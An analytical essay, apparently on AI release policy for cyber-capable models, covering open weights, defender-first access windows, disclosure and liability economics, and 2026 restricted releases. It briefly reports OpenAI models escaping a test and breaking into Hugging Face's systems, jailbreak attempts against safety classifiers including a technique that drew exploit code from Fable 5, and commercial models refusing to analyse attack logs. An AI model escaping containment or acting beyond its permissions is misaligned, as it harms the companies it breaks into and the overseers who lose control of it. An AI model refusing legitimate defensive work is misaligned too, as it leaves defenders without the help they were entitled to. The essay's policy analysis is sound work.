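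A share of 43.6 per cent therefore means that safeguarded release is best in that much of the space Commey chose to search. It is not a probability, because he makes no claim about how likely any part of that space is. The way an input is written can also affect the shares. The standard ranges let the ratio of attacker speed to defender speed run from 0.3 to 3. If the points are evenly spaced along that range, attackers are faster at 74 per cent of them. If the ratio were inverted and the points again evenly spaced, attackers would be faster at only 22 per cent.

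The simulation is more useful for identifying which inputs matter. When the July points are sorted by attacker speed, control is the best policy at 25.7 per cent of points in the slowest quarter and 11.4 per cent in the fastest. When they are sorted by opportunistic misuse, that share rises from 0.8 per cent in the lowest quarter to 38.4 per cent in the highest. Over these ranges, the choice between control and the other policies depends more on how many casual attackers a release would create than on how quickly sophisticated ones find a substitute. The productivity of wider participation also has a large effect. Safeguarded release is best at 27.8 per cent of points in the quarter where that productivity is lowest and 59.0 per cent in the quarter where it is highest.

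A separate test is how soon people can use a model after it is published. Broad release becomes less attractive if defenders take longer than sophisticated attackers to get the model running. A small hospital without suitable hardware may face such a delay when the weights are released.

### Which quantities the two sides dispute

The public argument about open weights is partly about benefits unrelated to security. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* has thirty signatories, including David Autor and Claudia Goldin. They expect open source AI to help new firms enter the market, increase competition, and serve nonprofits that can't afford closed models. In Commey's model, these benefits belong to the 0.260 in G. The signatories acknowledge "vigorous debate" about whether wider access creates new risks from malicious users, but don't try to settle it.

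Their historical example is encryption. Politicians feared that it would help criminals, but the signatories argue that the harm never became comparable to the economic benefits of an open internet. That is a good reason to expect large benefits from openness. But encryption mostly protects the person using it, so its history is weak evidence of how much harm could come from a model that finds ways into other people's computers.

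Opponents of open release accept many of these benefits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two sides disagree mainly about the security terms.

One of these is how much protection extra defenders add. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many technology companies, argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that many teams working separately will find and fix more flaws. In the model's terms, the letter claims that wider participation is highly productive. Google and OpenAI signed it, although both sell mostly closed models. But a chip maker like Nvidia gains from every additional model, as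 Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence than records of what defenders have done.

In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credited AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. This is good evidence that a project with many maintainers can use AI to fix flaws on a large scale. It is weaker evidence for open weights, because maintainers can also use closed models.

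An account with a closed provider may not give a defender access when it needs it, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Such a defender has no effective access under control, even though it is a paying customer, so its λD depends on the open models it can find. How often this happens is unknown, and a provider could prevent it by approving emergency responders in advance.

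The two sides also disagree about how much attackers gain. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues from long experience that attackers could already break into most networks when they chose to. If a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding them back, AI should by now have caused a visible surge in breaches, and Saxe saw none. In Commey's terms, the capability would add little for sophisticated attackers and a great deal for defenders, who have far more work than people to do it.

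The surge seems to have come since. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The agency found that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability and that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, which supports Saxe's point about flaws. AI instead made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. That is close to what Commey means by opportunistic misuse, the input that most favours control in the simulation. But the NCSC found that attackers use both cheap open models and hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. Only the use of open models results from open weights; illegal resale is a failure of controlled access, which Commey's illustrative values put at just 4 per cent of the misuse that an unrestricted release would allow.

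Amodei's case for caution rests on two other terms in the model. Nobody can withdraw published weights, which makes the one-time loss from release larger. Microsoft concedes this in its letter but argues that the answer is wider defence. Amodei also doubts that equal access helps defenders as much as attackers. In biology, for example, he worries that a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In the model, this means that attackers do far more harm with a capability than defenders prevent with it. Doubling the harm was enough to reverse the conclusion in the example above.

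Saxe and Amodei could both be right, since Saxe is writing about software and Amodei mainly about biological viruses. A patch can reach users within days, but a vaccine needs trials and factories. A laboratory whose model is good at both software and virology has a problem, because publishing the weights releases both capabilities. Amodei mentions research on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer. If a developer could use it to leave the biological knowledge out of the published copy, it could release the model for software defence without giving that knowledge to people who want to make a virus.

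## Giving defenders access first

The defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before everyone else, resembles an older practice in software security. A researcher who discovers a flaw usually tells the company that makes the program and waits before publishing so that the company can write a patch. Economists have asked how long the researcher should wait, and much of their reasoning carries over to AI models.

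### Why disclosure deadlines are neither short nor endless

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator that sets how long a vendor has before a flaw is made public, and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. The vendor pays the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of its customers' losses, so without a deadline it takes too long. The threat of publication makes it hurry, because attackers would then learn of the flaw. But publishing too early exposes customers before the vendor can finish a patch, so the best deadline is an intermediate one.

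In an invented example, customers lose 1 a day on average to attackers who find the flaw on their own while it is secret. After publication, they lose 20 a day until the patch arrives. A patch that takes t days costs the vendor 3,600/t, and the vendor bears a tenth of its customers' losses.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 42 | 85 | 849 | 933 |
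| 30 days | Day 42 | 85 | 279 | 363 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| None | Day 190 | 19 | 190 | 209 |

Any deadline between 43 and 189 days makes this vendor release its patch on the deadline. A deadline shorter than 43 days can't speed up the release further, because hurrying more would cost the vendor more than its share of the losses. The total cost is lowest at 60 days, which is also what the vendor would choose if it bore all the losses. The example ignores the protected period's effect on patch quality, which Arora and colleagues point out.

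The software industry settled on waiting 90 days before publicly disclosing a flaw, with a possible 30-day extension. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) says this works if attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before they find it, and users can install the patch before attackers use it to work out the flaw. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Attackers once needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, and now they need hours.

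*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) shows that disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. An attacker who finds flaws easily will attack anyway, but one who doesn't may learn of a flaw from the update. As AI makes searching easier, keeping any single flaw secret protects users less. A laboratory can still decide who gets the better search tool first, so the important decision about timing moves from the person who found a flaw to the laboratory that built the model.

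### A race between unequal pipelines

Landolt and colleagues analyse that decision as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and commits to a window of W rounds, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous generation. If W is zero, the release is public from the start. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which keeps both sides on the old model.

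The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws, and each can attempt one step per round. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, after which it can attack in every remaining round. Once the patch ships, more machines install it each round, so each attack does less damage. But the attacker can also compare the patched program with the old one and build an exploit from the difference.

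Each step succeeds with a probability that depends on the model the player uses. Shipping always succeeds but still takes one round. A step with success probability p takes 1/p rounds on average, so the average time for a whole pipeline is the sum of these waits. The next table applies this to the success rates that Landolt and colleagues estimate, assuming both sides use the same model and race over a single flaw.

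| Model | Average rounds until the exploit is ready | Average rounds until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

If both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the patch ships three rounds earlier but the exploit is ready more than four rounds earlier, so the attacker's average lead grows from 1.5 rounds to 3.1. If only the defender moves, the patch ships after 10.2 rounds and the exploit is ready after 11.7, so the defender leads by 1.5 rounds. The defender has Mythos Preview in both cases, so its position depends more on the gap between the two sides' capabilities than on the level they share.

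Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to its shorter pipeline, but judging from the table, this seems to be only part of the explanation. With GPT-4o or o4-mini, the defender would ship first on average despite having more steps. The attacker pulled ahead because newer models improved most at building exploits, where the estimated success rate per round rose from 0.04 with GPT-4o to 0.26 with Mythos Preview. The rate for testing patches only tripled, from 0.12 to 0.37. A future model that improved mainly at testing patches might help the defender even if everyone got it on the same day.

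A lead of 1.5 rounds also gives defenders little protection by itself. In the game, a patch takes nine rounds to reach every machine, so only about a sixth of machines would have it when the attacker was ready.

### How long the window should be

Landolt and colleagues solve the game for every possible window by starting from the last round and working backwards, finding each side's best move in each round. The laboratory then chooses the window with the highest payoff, which is the defender's welfare minus a fixed amount for each round of delay.

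The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing seven days. The software industry takes about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, so a patch in the game takes nine rounds to reach every machine. There are no public data on what a delay costs a laboratory, so the researchers try a range of costs and report their main results at 0.05 per round, on a scale where one round of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw costs 1.

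When both sides have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's welfare (−13.79 to −13.22). If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26. With two flaws, the laboratory's best window for giving defenders access first is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which raises welfare by 3.48 compared with public release. With one flaw, it is 12 rounds.

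To test how much the results depend on the estimated success rates, the researchers varied them at random, 150 times for each new model.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which a window is best | Median window | Fall in attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 rounds | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 rounds | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 rounds | 14% |
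| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 rounds | 23% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because in this game one side's loss is the other's gain, and a window only holds the attacker back, so it can't hurt the defender. A window is best whenever its benefit exceeds the cost of delay, and the draws vary the success rates but not that cost. A higher cost would shorten the window, so the 168 days depend partly on setting the cost at 0.05. They also depend on modelling two flaws, when a real operating system may have thousands. Landolt and colleagues regard the result as support for having a window, not as a precise estimate of its length.

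The game also has only one defender. In reality, a window excludes many defenders, and the model omits the protection they could have provided. It includes only the laboratory's own losses from delay, and the researchers acknowledge that a laboratory weighing those losses may choose a shorter window than society would want.

### Estimates from a panel of language models

Nobody has measured how often a model completes one step of patching or attacking in a week. Landolt and colleagues got their rates from five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each expert read the same benchmark results and developers' reports before estimating the success rates. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 so that no model would rate itself.

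Such a panel is cheap and easy to repeat, and some earlier studies found that groups of language models forecast almost as accurately as people. Those studies could check the forecasts against outcomes, but there are no outcomes to check the weekly success rates against. The five experts are also all GPT-5.1 playing different roles, so their opinions aren't independent. If the model overestimates how easily a vendor can test a patch, all five will probably do the same, and the spread between their answers won't reveal the mistake. The random draws use that spread as their measure of uncertainty, so they may understate how uncertain the estimates are.

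A shared mistake could matter a great deal, because the researchers' sensitivity analysis found that the rates for writing and testing patches had the most influence on the defender's welfare. If the testing rate with Mythos Preview were 0.20 instead of 0.37, the patch would take 12.5 rounds to ship, longer than an attacker with Opus 4.6 needs for an exploit. The window would still help by slowing the attacker, but the defender would no longer finish first.

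In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This suggests that vendors can keep up with more discoveries, but Mosk could not observe when users installed the patches.

Faster patch installation would also remove attackers' second option, building exploits from shipped patches, whatever window the laboratory chose. In the game, attackers stop doing this once a patch reaches every machine in about 16 days instead of 63.

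### Whether protection arrives in time

The attacker in this game can't improve its model until the window closes. Real attackers may steal the weights or download a comparable open model before then. If they find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, roughly what the recent cyber gaps imply, the chance that they still lack one after 168 days is about 40 per cent.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* accounts for the time selected defenders need to turn their access into working protection. They do this at the yearly rate μ, so deployment takes 1/μ years on average. The window between their access and the public release lasts τ years, and sophisticated attackers find a substitute at the rate λS. Defenders get a head start only if they finish deploying before the public release and before attackers have a substitute.

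The probability density of finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the probability that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to τ gives the probability of success:

μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λS = 4). A one-year window then succeeds with a probability of 0.11, and a window that never closed would succeed about as often, one time in nine.

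| Defenders' average deployment time | Attackers' average wait | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | Endless window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 38% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 63 days | 6 months | 64% | 73% | 74% | 74% |

The third row uses Commey's illustrative values, and the last uses the average repair time from Landolt and colleagues. If attackers need six months, extending a three-month window to a year raises the chance of success from 38 to 55 per cent. Cutting deployment time from 4.8 months to 63 days raises it to 64 per cent without extending the window. A laboratory may therefore achieve more by providing maintainers with engineers and money to test patches than by delaying the public release.

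The formula probably overstates how often short windows succeed. It assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate, so some finish within days, but real deployment has steps that always take time. If deployment always took 4.8 months and attackers needed six months on average, a three-month window would never succeed, and any window longer than 4.8 months would succeed 45 per cent of the time. In that case the laboratory would do better to end the window when defenders have deployed their patches than on a date set in advance, provided that defenders still had a reason to hurry.

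The formula also describes one representative defender, but defenders work at different speeds. A browser maker with a large security team may finish in weeks, while the volunteers who maintain a small library may never start, and attackers can then exploit the library.

A longer window is more likely to succeed but makes everybody else wait longer. Commey weighs these effects in his full simulation, where the best window at his illustrative values lasts 1.72 years. Its welfare score is −1.067, slightly better than the −1.112 for publishing safeguarded weights immediately. He warns against reading the length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. At 118 of the 642 simulated points where a defender-first window is the best policy, its advantage is less than 0.01, while the median advantage across all the points is 0.227. As attackers get faster, the best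 window shrinks towards zero, because waiting still has a downside and protects almost nobody.

### Giving defenders a reason to use the window

Extra time helps defenders only if they use it. The vendor in the disclosure problem hurries because publication is coming, and the defender in Landolt's game always does its best. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies a defender whose effort depends on how much it would lose in a breach.

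A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. The bank is liable for some share of the harm from a breach, and a larger share makes it search harder. The bank's liability is separate from the developer's. A window of early access lets the bank start searching before the attacker has the model.

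Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even when there is a window. Full liability would make the bank count all the harm, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon has a reason to search for them faster. The bank's extra spending then prevents less harm than it would against an attacker who didn't react, and it can cost more than the harm it prevents.

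Suppose a breach does harm of 100, and the attacker can either take its time or hurry.

| Bank's search | Bank's spending | Chance of a breach if the attacker takes its time | Chance of a breach if the attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65% | 69% |
| Moderate | 10 | 40% | 45% |
| Intensive | 25 | 15% | 28% |

Hurrying is expensive, so the attacker does it only if it raises the chance of a breach by more than 10 percentage points. Hurrying raises the chance that much only when the bank searches intensively.

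If the bank is liable for half the harm, it searches moderately, because an intensive search would cost another 15 and save it at most 12.5 in expected payments. The attacker takes its time, and the total cost to society is 10 in spending plus 40 in expected harm, or 50. If the bank is liable for all the harm, it searches intensively and the attacker hurries. The total is then 25 in spending plus 28 in expected harm, or 53. Full liability therefore makes a breach less likely but raises the total cost to society.

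A long enough window changes this result, because the bank can finish its intensive search before the attacker gets the model. If the attacker no longer gains by hurrying, full liability costs only 25 + 15 = 40. Gans likewise finds that the best level of liability never falls as the window lengthens. When the bank's initial exposure is small, full liability is best if the window is long enough.

Other people, however, have to wait for the model. The choice between withholding it, staging access and releasing it at once depends on how valuable wider access is. In the example, let V be the total value of wider access, and suppose the delay loses a tenth of it. Staged access with full liability is then worth 0.9V − 40, immediate release with half liability is worth V − 50, and withholding the model is worth nothing.

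- If V is below about 44, withholding is best, because wider access isn't worth the harm even after preparation.
- If V is between 44 and 100, staged access is best.
- If V is above 100, immediate release is best, because the delay costs more than the 10 that preparation saves.

The example also reproduces Gans's result that a shorter window and weaker liability can both be justified when wider access is more valuable. A regulator that sets the bank's liability without knowing the laboratory's release plan could therefore easily get it wrong.

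Gans finds that when better models improve search for both sides, staged access becomes the best policy in more circumstances, but the best window doesn't necessarily get longer. One likely reason is that the bank also finishes its search sooner. Landolt and colleagues' calculations fit this pattern, with a median window of 25 rounds for o4-mini and 12 for the much more capable Mythos Preview.

The bank in Gans's model repairs its own software, so it doesn't have to persuade millions of users to install anything. The results also hold only when initial exposure is small enough, so they may not apply to a bank with decades of neglected code.

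An older argument for partial liability doesn't depend on the attacker hurrying. *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2016) shows that a software provider liable for all damage spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting their effects. Lam proposes combining partial liability with a minimum security standard. A laboratory could set a comparable standard for an early-access window by admitting only organisations that agree to repair the flaws they find within a fixed time.

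### Limited release as a test

A laboratory may also restrict a model at first because it doesn't know how much harm the model will do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses this kind of limited release as a beta test. In the first period, the developer releases its system to some people. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but each additional person adds less information than the last and may add to the harm. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

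Suppose 1,000 possible users would each gain 10 in each period. The system is equally likely to be harmless or to do 40 of harm to other people per user. The expected harm is 20 per user, so releasing it to everyone would lose 10 per user on average. A test on m people shows whether the system is harmful with probability √(m/1,000). If it is harmless, releasing it to everyone in the second period is worth 10,000. The expected value of the test is therefore 5,000·√(m/1,000) − 10m, which is highest when m is about 62.

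A private developer would choose a larger test than is best for society, because it can charge users for what they gain but bears only part of the harm from each extra tester. It may also expect less harm than everyone else does.

| Who decides | People with access in the first period |
|---|---|
| A planner who counts all the harm | About 62 |
| A developer that bears 80% of the harm | 174 |
| A developer that bears half the harm or less | 1,000 |
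| A fully liable developer that sees only a 20% chance of harm | 1,000 |

Guerreiro and colleagues find that companies expose too many people to a system in the first period, and sometimes skip testing and release it to everyone. In the second period, companies may also release a system that a planner would withdraw.

The last row shows why liability is not enough when people disagree about the risk. The fully liable developer expects to pay 8 per user in damages and earn 10, so it sees no reason for a test. Full liability aligns its interests with society's only if it shares society's estimate of the harm.

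A regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the regulator's estimate. In the example, the charge would be 20 per user in the first period and the revised estimate in the second. The optimistic developer would no longer release to everyone, but would still test on 160 people instead of 62, because it is more confident that the results will be good. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed. But if developers that seem pessimistic pay less, an optimistic developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

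Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system immediately or must test it on a limited number of people. If it requires a test, it then uses the results to decide whether to approve the wider release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it sets the size of the test itself.

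The policy is optimal given the regulator's beliefs, so it depends on a good estimate of the risk. If those beliefs are too pessimistic, the public may wait years for something harmless. The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a test on 62 people does only 6 per cent as much harm as full release. But with a dual-use capability, one dangerous person among the 62 could do most of the damage.

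Testing also requires that the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. A laboratory can test a model under controlled access and publish the weights later, but it can't test by giving the weights to a few thousand strangers, because it couldn't get the copies back.

Protecting defenders and learning about harm also require different participants. Early access does the most good when given to trustworthy, skilled organisations responsible for widely used software. Their use of the model can show how often it makes mistakes or exceeds its instructions, but not what an extortion gang would do with it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real beta test, although Anthropic chose its participants for defensive work. To learn about misuse from an early-access window, a laboratory would need to add people who try to misuse the model under supervision, and measure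 how far they get.

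## Restricted releases in practice

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full weights in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two computer science graduates had already published their own replication of the full model in August. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, but the lack of evidence didn't prove them right, because a successful delay would also have left little evidence of misuse.

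The restricted models of 2026 are far more capable, and their developers were mainly worried about one ability, finding and exploiting flaws in software.

| Model | Restricted release | Who got access first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations | No public release; partners moved to Mythos 5 in June |
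| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | Anyone, but a weaker model answers security requests | Offline from 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 June | About 20 customers approved by the US government | OpenAI was approving defenders itself by August |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Announced 1 September | A small group of testers, for the strongest cyber functions | Paying customers got a version with limits |
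| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 28 October | Selected cyber defenders | Public release after 13 days |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | 5 November | Selected organisations in Daybreak Red | OpenAI plans to include all Daybreak Red customers |

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and similar models would soon reach people who might not use them safely. Anthropic wanted defenders to start before that happened.

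Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people rely on. The named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. It promised participants up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic's staff had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Maintainers had patched both by the time of the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash lets Anthropic prove later that it knew about a flaw, but an attacker can't work out the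 flaw from it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Mythos had helped it find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, according to Claw Times, which cites the technology site Engadget. This is better evidence of protection than a count of discoveries, because Mozilla also fixed the flaws.

News outlets also reported unauthorised access to Mythos. Anthropic can cut off an outsider who only uses the running model, but each organisation with access is another possible way in for outsiders, and Glasswing began with more than fifty organisations.

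### Fable 5, a public version with safeguards

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to offer models of that strength once it had better safeguards. Nine weeks later it launched two versions of one underlying model. It lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5, which was for Glasswing partners. Fable 5, for everyone else, had classifiers that routed requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers affected under 5 per cent of sessions.

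Fable 5 restricts functions instead of people. An accountant gets almost the full model without an identity check, while a software maintainer outside Glasswing can use it for most work but not for finding flaws.

The arrangement depends on how well the classifiers work. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to earn a reward for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and none succeeded. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks, so it tried to make them slow and expensive. To help detect attacks, it also began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days, which business customers with confidential data may not welcome.

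Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit may then unlock only harmless work. This margin also causes mistaken refusals for honest users. It affects biologists most, because Fable 5 initially passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

### Government control in June

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both new models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

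Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers, because they already had adequate substitutes.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the result had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that he told reporters almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. The government's reasoning is harder to judge, because the order was still unpublished when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic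 "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it. Officials may have feared that a small bypass would lead to a larger one, and nobody could have ruled that out in three days.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Fable 5 had more safeguards but stayed off for another five days. This makes more sense if officials were controlling access by identity, because they could check a short list of American defenders but not Fable 5's many users.

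OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. At the government's request, it limited the model to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration and did not name them. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold and that government approval of customers should not become the long-term rule. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, objected that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

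These restrictions are no longer in force, and the developers again choose who can use their models. The government lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. By August, Axios reported, OpenAI was offering Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails to defenders in its Daybreak programme. In September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic introduced three access tiers that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

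The government kept some influence through voluntary arrangements. An executive order in early June had set up a framework, described as voluntary, for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. After the dispute, Anthropic promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, computing power for testing, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

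None of these promises would prevent another order like the one in June. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
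- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic found. An official using this scale would have to compare a model with its substitutes before ordering anyone to withdraw it.

### Astra, Carbon and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, in August because it might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model it had rated Critical. During testing, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and used them together.

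In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test, and it believes they would have prevented the attack. Before releasing Astra, it paused some training, strengthened isolation and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. It warned that the new safeguards might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security, and conceded that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

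Google released Carbon first to some cyber defenders and planned to extend access through its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the purpose as a head start for high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, whose work protects many other people. The German site KIberblick reports that the programme has over 650 partners. Applicants go through a background check, and only their internal security teams may use the models. They must log their use and may not pass access on.

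Another reason Google started small was to get feedback for refining Carbon's safeguards before a wider release, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*. Kavukcuoglu announced the wider release on 10 November.

Outside defenders got Carbon only 13 days before the public did, and the industry takes an average of 63 days to repair a flaw, so many of the flaws they found were probably still open at the public release. Google's own teams had started earlier, and attackers may not have gotten the same help from the public version because it has safeguards. But the restriction may have been more useful for testing those safeguards than for giving defenders time to patch.

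OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has stayed restricted for longer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises the company's results. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

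Mozilla had already fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos, yet a newer model found dozens of serious ones a few months later. Some may have been in new code, but one round of early access, as in the spring releases, evidently does not remove all the flaws from a large program. Defenders may need a new head start with each generation of models.

### Why the results don't show whether restriction worked

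Measuring the effect of a restriction requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. If successful attacks rise from 100 a month to 150 after a restricted release, the restriction may have either reduced attacks or increased them. It prevented 50 attacks a month if an open release would have led to 200, but it caused 30 a month if an open release would have helped so many defenders that attacks reached only 120.

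The Firefox fixes show that a skilled team with early access can remove many flaws, but they don't provide that comparison, because Mozilla might have removed the same flaws if everyone had got Mythos on the same day. The benefit of early access depends on whether attackers would have found and used the flaws before Mozilla's users had the update. We can't infer the number of attacks prevented from the 271 fixes, since some of the flaws might never have led to an attack and one might have led to thousands.

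Mosk's study is more informative because it compares firms with and without early access to Mythos Preview. The extra disclosures it found are evidence of how much defenders gain from access, but they don't measure how much society gains from keeping others out. Anthropic also chose firms that were well placed to use the model, so a small firm might gain less. A developer could better measure the benefit to defenders by admitting qualified applicants in random order and comparing how quickly they repaired their software, but it still wouldn't know what the attackers it excluded would have done.

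The rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 is equally hard to interpret. It happened while the strongest cyber models were restricted, so restriction did not prevent AI-assisted attacks in general. But some of the attackers used open models, which anyone could download regardless of the restrictions on Mythos. Those restrictions may have prevented worse attacks, or the attackers may not have needed stronger models.

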